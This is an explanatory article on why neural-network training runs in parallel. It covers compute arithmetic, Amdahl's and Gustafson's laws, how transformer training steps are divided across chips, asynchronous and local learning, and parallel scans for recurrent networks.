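# Why Neural Network Training Runs in Parallel, and What That Means for AI Hardware and Scale

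## What does training involve, and what makes a computation parallel?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, and training uses examples to find good values for those settings. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks. Training a large one takes far more arithmetic than a single chip can do in a useful amount of time. In *Deep Learning in Parallel*, a lecture at the University of Maryland, Singh estimated that one such job would take 172 years on one graphics chip. Developers finish in weeks or months because they split the arithmetic among thousands of chips that work at the same time.

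Not every computation allows that. Some can be split into pieces that many machines work on at once, some have to run in order from start to finish, and most are a mixture. The mixture in neural networks has shaped the chips that companies build for AI, the size of the models, and the options of governments that want to influence either. Understanding how requires knowing what happens during training and what computer scientists mean when they call a computation parallel.

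### How a network trains

Researchers call the settings weights, or parameters, and arrange them in rectangular tables of numbers called matrices. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix to get a new list, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, to every number in the new list. The output becomes the input of the next layer. The nonlinear functions account for very little of the arithmetic, but without them a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer can, because multiplying by two matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by one other matrix.

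A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI study of how such models improve with size, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues started from 16.2 billion words of web text, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. Their vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

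The loss is a single number that measures how bad those predictions are. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, and training lowers the loss from somewhere near that value.

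OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022) describes training as a loop. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of training examples through the layers from first to last to get predictions. The backward pass then goes from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimiser, a fairly short procedure such as the widely used Adam, takes the average gradient for the batch and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This completes one step, and the next step uses a new batch and the updated weights.

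Kaplan and colleagues normally used batches of 512 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, and ran 250,000 steps. That is about 524,000 tokens per batch and 131 billion per run, so a run went through the full data set nearly six times.

### How much arithmetic

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (an addition, say, or a multiplication) on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of them done per second. Training compute, the total for a whole run, follows a rule of thumb:

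training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations come from the forward pass, where each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. The other four come from the backward pass. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a technical guide, shows that each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, each with the same number of operations. One computes the gradient for the layer's weights. The other computes the gradient for the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue the backward pass into the previous layer.

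A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues was an early source of the rule, and by 2025 *Distillation Scaling Laws* could call it the familiar expression. For the study's largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the standard 131 billion tokens, the rule gives about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A machine running at a constant 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need nearly 14 days.

This approximation leaves out the arithmetic of attention, the operation that compares each token with the others in the same passage. That arithmetic grows, per token, with the length of the passage. According to How To Scale Your Model, it equals the rest only when the passage is eight times as long as the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model, which for a large model means about 64,000 tokens. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and for them the parameters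 to count are the ones in use.

How long a training run takes on many chips depends as much on the order of the operations as on their number.

### Work and the serial chain

The obvious way to add 1,024 numbers is to keep a running total. This takes 1,023 additions, and each one after the first needs the previous result, so extra helpers would not speed it up.

The 1,024 numbers can instead be added in pairs. Adding the first to the second, the third to the fourth and so on, all at the same time, leaves 512 numbers. Pairing those leaves 256, and after ten rounds only the total remains. This still takes 1,023 additions (512 + 256 + 128 and so on down to 1), but the longest sequence in which each addition needs the result of an earlier one falls from 1,023 to 10.

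*Parallel Algorithms*, by Blelloch and Maggs, begins with this same example and names the two quantities. The work is the total number of operations, and the depth is the length of the longest chain of dependencies, or the serial chain. It calls work divided by depth the parallelism of the method, which is the largest speed-up that any number of processors can give. Here the parallelism is 1,023 / 10, or about 102.

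Finishing in ten rounds takes 512 adders, most of which are idle after the first round. With 32 adders, the sum takes 36 rounds, which is still 28 times faster than with one adder, and the adders are rarely idle. *Introduction to Parallelism and Concurrency* (Deibel, 2012) gives two general lower limits on running time, the work divided by the number of processors and the length of the serial chain. When there are few processors, the first limit is the higher one, and adding processors reduces the running time almost in proportion. Once there are enough that the serial chain sets the running time, adding more doesn't help.

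A different method for the same problem may have a much shorter serial chain. Deibel gives the example of computing every running total of a list as well as the final sum. Adding the numbers in order makes each total depend on the previous one, but a technique that Ladner and Fischer published in 1977 computes all the totals with two sweeps through a tree of partial sums. This requires some extra additions, but the chain again grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. There is no general recipe for such rearrangements, though. If each stage can depend in an arbitrary way on the result of the previous one, the stages have to run in order.

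### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that even a small serial part greatly limits how much parallel processing can speed up a computation. He was defending the single fast processor against proposals to connect many together. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went to managing data, or "housekeeping", which appeared to be sequential. He thought designers might halve that share in a machine dedicated to one purpose but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

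His paper has no equations in it. The formula that now carries his name is a later distillation: if a share s of the work is serial and N processors divide the rest perfectly,

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

However large N becomes, the speed-up stays below 1/s. If 1% of the work is serial, the limit is 100. A table from Livermore Computing, the computing centre of a US national laboratory, shows that 1,000 processors give a speed-up of 91 and 100,000 give 99.9, so using a hundred times as many processors increases the speed by less than a tenth.

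For two decades this encouraged scepticism about machines with very many processors. In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could make a practical program run more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on a single processor (Denning, 1988, *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*). A group at Sandia National Laboratories then used 1,024 processors to achieve speedups of more than 500 on three scientific problems. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports that when the group let the problems grow to fill the machine, the speedups rose to 1,021 for stresses in a beam, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,016 for unstable fluid flow.

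Gustafson's explanation was that Amdahl's formula keeps the problem size fixed, which people rarely do outside academic research. When they get a bigger machine, they run a finer simulation in the same time. The parallel work grows with the machine, while serial work such as loading the program stays roughly the same. Livermore Computing gives the example of a grid calculation with 85 seconds of parallel work and 15 seconds of serial work. Doubling the grid's dimensions and halving the time step raises the parallel work to 680 seconds but leaves the serial work at 15. The serial share falls from 15% to about 2%, and the maximum speed-up rises from under 7 to 46.

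Gustafson proposed a different formula for this situation:

scaled speed-up = N − (N − 1) × s′

With 100,000 processors and 1% serial work, this gives a speedup of about 99,000, compared with 99.9 from Amdahl's formula. The results differ because the two percentages are shares of different things. In Amdahl's formula, s is the serial share of the time one processor would take, while s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, where the parallel work already takes much less time. Denning pointed out that both measures follow from Amdahl's law, given different assumptions about how problem size relates to the number of processors. Newspapers had been reporting that the Sandia group had disproved the law.

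A weakness of the scaled figures is that they compare the parallel run with a hypothetical run of the enlarged problem on one processor. A speed-up of 1,021 therefore does not mean that anyone got an old answer 1,021 times sooner. Amdahl's cap still applies when someone needs a particular result faster, which engineers call strong scaling. There is much more room for speed-up when someone would be happy with a larger result in the same time, which is called weak scaling. Deibel's example of weak scaling is computer graphics, where extra processors have been used to draw more elaborate monsters because few people want ten-year-old monsters drawn faster.

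### When the pieces have to talk

Both formulas assume that the parallel part divides perfectly. In practice processors may need results from each other, and sending those takes time.

At one extreme are tasks that programmers call embarrassingly parallel, because their parts are almost independent. Livermore Computing gives the example of reversing the colour of every pixel in a black-and-white image. The image can be split among a thousand machines, and none of them needs data from another. Livermore's contrasting example is heat spreading across a surface. Each machine can compute the temperatures in one patch, but the temperature at the edge of a patch depends on the patch beside it, so machines with neighbouring patches must exchange data at every time step.

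Passing messages between processors can also limit the speed-up. Suppose a calculation takes one processor 1,000 seconds and needs one second of message-passing however many processors share it. On 1,000 processors, the arithmetic takes one second and the messages take another, so the speed-up is 500 and each processor spends half its time waiting. Adding processors shortens only the arithmetic, so the speed-up can never reach 1,000, even though no step of the arithmetic is serial. Denning makes a version of this argument using points on a grid. In his account of the Sandia work, the remedy was to give each processor plenty to compute between messages.

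Two properties of a link determine how long a message takes. Latency is the delay before even a tiny message arrives, and bandwidth is the amount of data the link can move per second. The two vary separately. The University of Virginia's *Parallel Computing Fundamentals* describes Ethernet, the common office and data-centre network, as having fairly good bandwidth but quite high latency. On a link with a latency of 10 microseconds and a bandwidth of 10 gigabytes per second, a one-kilobyte message takes 10.1 microseconds. Nearly all of that is latency, so ten times the bandwidth would hardly shorten it. A ten-gigabyte message takes a full second, and the latency is negligible. Programs that send many small messages can therefore save time by combining them into fewer large ones.

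Training falls somewhere between the two extremes. A network can process the examples in a batch separately, much as the machines handle their pixels, and Singh lists "embarrassingly parallel" among the advantages of sharing a batch out among chips. But as Singh describes in the same lecture, the chips have to combine their gradients, since they all need the same new weights for the next step. OpenAI calls training on a cluster "a single synchronized calculation". *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives an example in which a batch takes four seconds to compute and one more to synchronise, so communication takes up a fifth of the training time. *Agora* (2026), a proposal for training over the internet, points out that one slow or broken chip can stall the whole run, because a step cannot end until every participant has finished.

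Where training lies between the pixels and the spreading heat affects how many chips one run can use and how far apart they can be.

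## Which parts of training can run at the same time?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate attention with ordinary layers of weights. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), a study of how to train transformers faster, sorts the operations in a training step into matrix products, normalisations and element-wise operations. An element-wise operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, treats each number separately, so all the numbers can be processed at the same time. A normalisation rescales a list of numbers using a total over the whole list. Adding in pairs keeps the number of additions that must happen one after another small.

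Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. A large transformer represents each token as a list of around 10,000 numbers. Multiplying that list by a weight matrix uses each number 10,000 times or more, while an element-wise operation does only a few calculations per number. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) therefore treats the smaller operations as negligible. The number of chips that can share a training step depends mainly on how its matrix multiplications can be divided.

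### Inside a matrix product

Let each row of a matrix A hold the numbers for one token in the batch, and let B be a layer's weight matrix. The layer computes C = AB. The entry in row i and column j of C is

c_ij = a_i1 × b_1j + a_i2 × b_2j + … + a_iK × b_Kj

where K is the length of each token's list. This takes one row of A and one column of B. It does not involve any other entry of C, so with enough hardware a computer could work out all the entries at once.

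*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions and training schedule of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. Its largest training batches held 2,048 passages of 8,192 tokens each, or about 16.8 million tokens, and some of its weight matrices measure 16,384 by 53,248. Multiplying a full batch by one of these matrices gives about 890 billion entries, each the sum of 16,384 products. All the multiplications can happen at once, and adding the products in pairs takes 14 rounds. The matrix product therefore takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, but the longest chain in which each operation depends on the previous one has only 15 operations.

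The backward pass has the same structure. Write G for the gradient for C, which has one number for each entry of C. Changing a_ik affects only row i of C, and it changes c_ij at the rate b_kj. The gradient for a_ik is therefore the sum of g_ij × b_kj over all j, which is again one row times one column. The same reasoning for the weights gives the second of these two formulas:

gradient for A = G × Bᵀ

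gradient for B = Aᵀ × G

The raised T, read "transposed", means that rows and columns swap places. These two backward products contribute to the factor of six in the rule for training compute. Each takes as much computation as the forward product and can be split into parallel work just as well.

Both formulas use G, but neither uses the other's result. The previous layer's calculation uses only the gradient for A, so a chip can compute the gradient for the weights at any time before the end of the step, including when it would otherwise be idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a scheduling method from 2024 that uses this flexibility. About a third of the arithmetic in a step is therefore outside the main sequence of calculations that must run in order.

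### Splitting the batch

The loss for a batch is the average of the losses for its examples, and the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. So for a batch of n examples,

batch gradient = (gradient for example 1 + … + gradient for example n) / n

All n gradients use the same weights, and none depends on another. Suppose four examples give gradients of 2, 4, −1 and 3 for some weight. A chip with the first two examples computes a sum of 6, and a chip with the other two computes 2. The total is 8 and the average is 2, the same result a single chip would get.

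The formula for the weight gradient, Aᵀ × G, contains this sum. Each token has one row in A and one in G, and the product sums over tokens. Each chip can therefore compute the sum for some of the tokens, and adding the chips' results gives the full gradient.

The match is exact in algebra but only very close in practice, because computers round after each addition and adding in a different order changes the last digits. Meta's engineers compared the loss under different ways of splitting the work and fixed several numerical problems they found. They also added up gradients in a more precise number format than they used for most of the arithmetic.

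### What divides and what does not

A training step can run in parallel across four dimensions: examples, positions in a text, the width of the matrices, and experts.

The whole text is available during training, so the model can predict the token after position 500 without waiting for its prediction at position 499. Attention makes positions depend on each other, but each position needs only numbers that the layer computes from the layer's input, so all positions can go through each layer at the same time. Recurrent networks, an older design, cannot do this because they pass a running summary from each token to the next. When a text is split across chips, the chips must exchange the numbers that attention needs. Meta split each text across 16 groups of chips when it trained Llama on texts of 131,072 tokens.

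A layer can be split across its width by putting different columns of its weight matrix on different chips. OpenAI points out that chips can also compute different parts of the same sum and add them afterwards. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains alternative blocks of weights called experts. How To Scale Your Model describes the experts as independent, with each token typically going to two of them, so different experts can process different tokens at the same time.

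Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are few other ways to split training. A single matrix product can be split only along its batch dimension and its width (they treat positions as part of the batch). Splitting the work further means giving different chips different matrix products, which belong either to different experts or to different layers.

Different layers can run at the same time only on different examples. Developers put layers on different chips, and as on an assembly line, one group of examples can be in layer 50 while another is in layer 10. This keeps more chips busy, but each example still has to go through every layer in order, and then back through them in reverse. The LessWrong post *how fast can we perform a forward pass* points out that if a forward pass takes one second, running 1,000 in parallel does not reduce the time for one to a millisecond.

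Steps have to run in order too, since each one starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

| Dimension | Size in Llama 3.1 405B | Does it divide? |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in a full batch | 2,048 | Yes |
| Positions in a passage | 8,192 | Yes, with exchanges for attention |
| Matrix width | 16,384 or 53,248 for the largest matrices | Yes, with exchanges of partial results |
| Experts | One block per layer | Only in models with several |
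| Layers | 126 | No |
| Steps | About 1.1 million | No |

### How long is the chain?

One full-size training step of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the rule of thumb 6 × 405 billion parameters × 16.8 million tokens. In a run on 16,384 GPUs, Meta measured about 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. At that rate, one GPU would need 28 hours for the step, while all 16,384 together need about six seconds.

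The chain within a step is short by comparison. A transformer layer first multiplies its input by three weight matrices, which it can do simultaneously. It then computes two products inside attention, one after the other, and multiplies the result by another weight matrix. The rest of the layer adds two more stages, which makes six matrix products in sequence. With 126 layers and a backward pass of the same length, the chain is about 1,500 products long. Counting the individual additions within products and normalisations would lengthen it to a few tens of thousands of operations. Dividing work by depth (the length of this chain), as Blelloch and Maggs do, gives a parallelism of around 10¹⁵.

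Meta used batches of 4 million tokens for the first 252 million tokens, then 8 million, and 16 million after 2.87 trillion. Reaching 15.6 trillion tokens this way takes roughly 1.1 million steps, close to the 1.2 million in Meta's schedule for adjusting the size of its updates. The whole run therefore has about 1.7 billion matrix products in sequence, and its total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken one GPU 3,000 years.

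Training is a chain of a million steps, each of which depends on the one before, but every step contains enough arithmetic to occupy thousands of chips. Repeated hashing, by contrast, gains almost nothing from a second computer. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string of apparently random bits. If someone hashes a password, hashes the result, and continues a billion times, nobody knows how to find the last value without computing all the earlier ones, and each hash is a tiny calculation with little to divide between machines.

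A hash chain also tolerates no error, since changing one bit of an input scrambles every hash after it. Training can tolerate small errors, because a gradient computed from slightly outdated weights usually points in roughly the right direction. This has encouraged researchers to look for ways to start a training step before the previous one has finished.

### Could there be fewer steps?

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so the model can learn more from each step and train in fewer steps. In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier and found that doubling the number of machines contributing to each step, from 50 to 100, cut the steps required from 137,500 to 76,200. The benefit shrinks as batches grow.

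Parallel chips can reduce noise, but theory suggests they would gain little from exploring many settings of the weights at once. Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018), in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization*, studied algorithms that look for the lowest point of a function and can request its gradient at many points in each round. They proved that in most high-dimensional cases, these parallel requests hardly reduce the number of rounds unless the number of requests per round is exponential in the number of dimensions. Their proof constructs functions with a series of hidden directions, so that each round reveals at most one new direction. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) proves a related limit, but notes that parallel requests had recently produced exponential speed-ups for combinatorial problems.

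These theorems cover the worst case among convex functions, which have a single valley. They show that no general-purpose shortcut exists, but one could still exist for neural networks, because a neural network's loss is not convex and was not designed to be hard to minimize.

### Letting layers learn separately

*Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (2016) used the term "update locking" for the constraint that a layer cannot update its weights until the rest of the network has run forward and the gradient has come back. It proposed training a small additional model to predict the gradient, so that the layer could update immediately.

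Local learning goes further and doesn't use the gradient from later layers. It divides the network into blocks and gives each its own small output network and loss, so each block learns to predict the next token by itself. A batch still passes through the blocks in order, but the first block can start on the next batch while later blocks work on the current one. With four equal blocks, the chain of steps that must happen in order over the whole run could in principle shrink to about a quarter of its length.

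A block trained this way is not optimized to produce useful input for the next one. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) identifies this as a major limitation, because local updates tend to discard information that later layers could use, and proposes wider layers as a remedy. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in language models of about 125 million and 400 million parameters. With their best design, the larger model's loss was higher than under ordinary training by 0.027 with two blocks and by 0.062 with four. In tests with four blocks, the first block alone did almost as well as the full stack. The output networks also increased training compute by 48% in the best four-block version of the larger model, and the comparison did not adjust for this.

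Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, got closer to ordinary training by having all blocks share a copy of the final output layer from the previous step. Their largest model had 2 billion parameters. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 20.9 with backpropagation, 21.6 with two blocks and 22.2 with four. Blocks that do not wait for a gradient also need less memory, which in one set-up raised throughput to as much as 1.44 times that of the best backpropagation run they measured. In another set-up, where each chip handled whole examples, the 2-billion-parameter model trained more slowly than with backpropagation. These are the strongest results so far for local learning in language models, but Llama 3.1 405B used about 200,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs.

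### Letting steps overlap

Overlapping the steps was once common. Chen and colleagues described asynchronous training as typical in 2016. Each machine fetched the latest weights, computed a gradient and sent it back without waiting for the others, so other machines had already changed the weights by the time the gradient arrived. With 40 machines training an 18-layer image model, the average gradient was about 14 updates out of date for the top layer and 39 for the bottom one.

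To measure the damage, they deliberately used old gradients to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The error rate rose from 0.36% to 0.47% when the gradients were 20 steps old and to 0.79% when they were 50 steps old, and training became unstable beyond a delay of about 15 steps. As an alternative, they used synchronous training with a few spare machines, so that each step could use the first gradients to arrive and ignore the slowest. On the image classifier, this was about half a percentage point more accurate than asynchronous training. It took 3 hours longer with 53 machines, but finished 6 hours sooner with 106 and 18 hours sooner with 212.

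Recent work suggests that a short, constant delay does much less harm with the right optimiser. In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) trained models with gradients that were always one step late. For a model with 360 million parameters and AdamW, the usual optimiser, the loss rose by 0.28, so the probability assigned to the correct token fell by about a quarter on average. With a newer optimiser, Muon, the loss rose by only 0.012. They then added a correction in which the computer uses each late gradient to work out what the previous update should have been, and adds the difference to the current update. A 10-billion-parameter model trained this way on 200 billion tokens reached a loss of 1.906, the same as with synchronous training.

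This method is meant to eliminate idle time on chips that hold different layers. It does little to shorten the chain of steps, since a delay of one step lets at most two steps overlap. Longer delays remain difficult. In some asynchronous schemes, the delay grows with the number of groups the layers are split into. *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (2025) reports better results with eight groups than a synchronous baseline, but according to Zmushko and colleagues, the same line of work found a loss more than 0.2 higher with 16. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) describes a correction that kept performance stable with up to 32 groups in a 95-million-parameter model.

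Developers have mostly stayed with synchronous training. OpenAI reported in 2022 that asynchronous schemes hurt learning efficiency. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, still describes synchronisation at every step as the norm, though it proposes an alternative in which groups of chips train separately and merge their weights from time to time. Synchronous training is attractive partly because spreading a batch over more chips leaves the calculation unchanged apart from rounding, so developers do not have to work out again how the model will learn. Large runs have also had plenty of independent work within each step, which reduces the need to overlap steps. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs with the same batch size, the share of the chips' peak speed that went into useful training fell only from 43% to 41%. Overlapping the steps could have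 recovered some of the lost time, but at the risk of a worse model after a very expensive run.

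## Why did designs that train in parallel replace those that do not?

Until about 2017, the leading neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that summarises everything read so far. At each token it computes a new state from the old one:

h(t) = f(h(t − 1), x(t))

Here x(t) is the list of numbers for token t, and f is the same function at every position. In the simplest version, f multiplies the old state by a weight matrix, adds x(t), and applies tanh, a nonlinear function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Two later versions, the LSTM (1997) and the GRU (2014), use gates to control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

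A recurrent network cannot compute state 500 before state 499, so each layer needs n steps in sequence to process a text of n tokens. Adding layers adds few steps to the sequence, because the second layer can work on token 1 while the first works on token 2, but the total cannot fall below n. For the 8,192-token passages used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a recurrent network would need more than 8,000 updates in a row for the forward pass and as many again for the backward pass. Llama itself needs about 750 matrix products in a row for each pass, and a longer passage hardly changes that number.

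Chips can still process many texts side by side, but long texts take up a lot of memory, which limits how many fit at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues pointed this out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer.

### Training on every position at once

The transformer has no running state. In each attention layer, every position produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer scores how well a position's query matches each key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. For a whole text, with one row per position in the matrices Q, K and V, this is

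attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

where d is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. The formula has two matrix products, and no position waits for another.

In training, the known text serves as both input and answer. Given "The ship left the harbour", the model receives the first four words and predicts the last four, one at each position. Without a mask, it could copy the answer for position 2 from the input at position 3. The mask prevents this by setting the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. One pass then gives a prediction at every position, each based only on the text up to that point.

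Vaswani and colleagues compared how the computation in different layers grows with the number of tokens (n) and the length of each token's list (d). They included convolutional layers, which combine each token with its neighbours in a window of k tokens.

| Layer | Arithmetic | Operations in sequence | Steps between distant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | n² × d | Constant | Constant |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
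| Convolutional | k × n × d² | Constant | About log n |

The last column concerns quality more than speed. In a recurrent network, information from the first token reaches the last only if every update in between preserves it, and the gradient has to pass back through the same updates. Attention connects the two tokens directly.

The team trained its base transformer on eight GPUs in 12 hours, taking 100,000 steps of about 0.4 seconds each. The model scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A larger transformer scored 28.4 after 3.5 days of training. Google's recurrent system had scored 24.6 with about the same training compute as the larger transformer. Combining several recurrent networks raised that score to 26.3 but took eight times the compute.

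These compute figures are estimates based on chip time. Eight chips running for 12 hours at 9.5 trillion FLOP/s each gives the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP listed for the base model. A design that left the chips partly idle would therefore appear to use more arithmetic than it did, so the comparison reflects both how good a design is and how well it suits GPUs.

### What the transformer gave up

Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons in attention. This mattered little for translating sentences, which usually had fewer tokens than the 512 numbers that represented each token, but it requires a lot of computation for a text of a million tokens.

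Writing new text also remains serial, because the model has to produce each token before it can compute the next. The model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory as well. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated that an ordinary attention layer in a model with 7 billion parameters stores 512 megabytes for a text of about 32,000 tokens. A modern recurrent layer stores about one megabyte, however long the text is.

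The third drawback is a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. For example, a model might read a long list of swaps in a shell game with five cups and have to say where the first cup ended up. A recurrent network can hold the arrangement in its state and apply each swap as it reads. A transformer has the same number of layers whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand, so it can't add sequential steps within a pass as the list grows.

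Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise. They proved that if the number of bits in each number inside a transformer grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, a circuit of constant depth can do everything the transformer does in one pass. Each gate in the circuit checks whether the number of its inputs that are on reaches a threshold. Complexity theorists call the problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰, and they conjecture that the shell game and solving systems of linear equations are outside it. If they are right, no transformer can solve either problem exactly, in one pass, at every length.

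Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. They called this the parallelism tradeoff. Since parallel training made very large models practical, these limits might come with scale itself. They also said the limits might instead help models learn by narrowing the options.

Despite the theorem, present models may still be deep enough for problems of realistic size. Swaps can be merged in pairs, like the numbers in a sum, so 1,024 of them take ten rounds. A network that used a few layers per round would need only a few dozen layers. But training may not find that solution. When Merrill, Li and colleagues trained a transformer on a task of this kind, its accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while a recurrent network's accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

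### Writing down the intermediate steps

The 2022 proof does not cover a model that takes its own output as input. If a transformer writes down the arrangement of the cups after each swap, the text serves as a recurrent state, and each new token adds another pass through all the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states that the number of serial computations is limited by the number of layers when the model writes no steps, and rises to T when it writes T steps.

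How much this helps depends on how many steps the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that for an input of n tokens, a number of steps proportional to log n adds little. With about n steps, a transformer can simulate any machine that has a fixed number of states, which is enough to solve the shell game. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

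In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that slightly more steps, such as n^1.01 instead of n, let transformers solve problems they could not solve before. This holds for any reasonable budget of at least n steps. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture and builds on a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

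Written reasoning avoids the limit by making the computation serial again, but only while the model is writing. If the reasoning already exists as text, a transformer can train on all of it at once. In reinforcement learning, however, the model has to write its own attempts during training, and it writes each one serially.

### Recurrence without the waiting

Some recurrent networks can train in parallel too. The requirement is that each state depends on the previous one in a linear way:

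h(t) = a(t) × h(t − 1) + b(t)

The values a(t) and b(t) depend on the token at position t but not on the state, so a computer can work them all out at the start. Substituting one step into the next gives

h(t) = a(t)a(t − 1) × h(t − 2) + a(t)b(t − 1) + b(t)

which is again one multiplication and one addition. A step (a₁, b₁) followed by a step (a₂, b₂) is therefore the same as the single step

(a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂)

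Suppose each step (a, b) multiplies the state by a and then adds b. Applying the steps (2, 1), (3, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 3) in order, starting from a state of zero, gives the states 1, 5, 9 and 21. In the first round, the parallel method merges each step with the one before it. In the second, it merges each result with the one two places earlier.

| Position | Step | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
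| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (6, 5) | (6, 5) |
| 3 | (1, 4) | (3, 6) | (6, 9) |
| 4 | (2, 3) | (2, 11) | (12, 21) |

Each pair in the last column covers the text from its start to that position. Because the starting state was zero, the second number in each pair is the state, and all four match. Every round doubles the distance covered, so 8,192 tokens need 13 rounds. This method is a parallel scan. It works the same way as the method for computing running totals but uses a different rule for merging.

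The scan fails for the older networks because they apply tanh at each step. Two linear steps can be combined into one, described by a single pair of numbers, but a tanh inside another tanh does not simplify, so the formula gets longer with every step.

In real networks the state is a list or a matrix of numbers, and a(t) is a matrix. Merging steps then means multiplying matrices, which takes too much computation unless the matrices have a simple structure. Mamba, a design from 2023, uses diagonal matrices, so each number in the state evolves separately. It trains quickly but, in theory, can track the cups no better than a transformer. DeltaNet adds a simple correction that lets the numbers mix, and with the right settings one step can swap two numbers.

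In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked out how much parallelism these designs lose. The circuit depth a transformer needs grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and that logarithm is 16 to 20 for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. Linear recurrences multiply that depth by about three at most. Nonlinear ones probably need depth that grows with the square of the logarithm, which is 256 to 400, and more if their numbers can have many bits. There is a real tradeoff between parallelism and what a design can compute, but transformers are apparently not the best compromise, because some linear recurrences are almost as parallel and can do things that transformers apparently cannot.

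### Bringing back nonlinear recurrence

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, trains nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel. It starts with a guess for every state in the text and replaces f with a straight-line approximation around each guess, which makes the whole recurrence linear. A parallel scan solves this linear recurrence, and the solution becomes the next guess. In the worst case this takes as many rounds as there are tokens, which would save no time, but three rounds were enough for the project's versions of the LSTM and GRU. The method ran up to 665 times faster than processing the tokens one at a time.

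The team trained models with about 7 billion parameters. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 and the GRU 9.19 (lower is better), compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2, a linear recurrence. To limit the computation in the scan, the team used diagonal matrices, so the numbers in a state could not mix within a step. Even so, single layers of the LSTM and the GRU learned to tell perfectly whether a string has an odd number of ones, while Mamba2 and attention did little better than guessing.

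ParaRNN is consistent with the theory about depth. Three scans are a shallow computation, so a network that can always be evaluated in three scans cannot be doing the long serial calculations that nonlinear recurrence allows in principle.

The network in *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (Gaudreault and Mao, 2026) instead combines states in a balanced tree, with a nonlinear function at every merge, so the chain of sequential steps grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. It did well on tests with artificial languages, which are much simpler than ordinary text. *ParaTTT* (2026) applies repeated refinement, like ParaRNN's, to layers whose memory is a small neural network.

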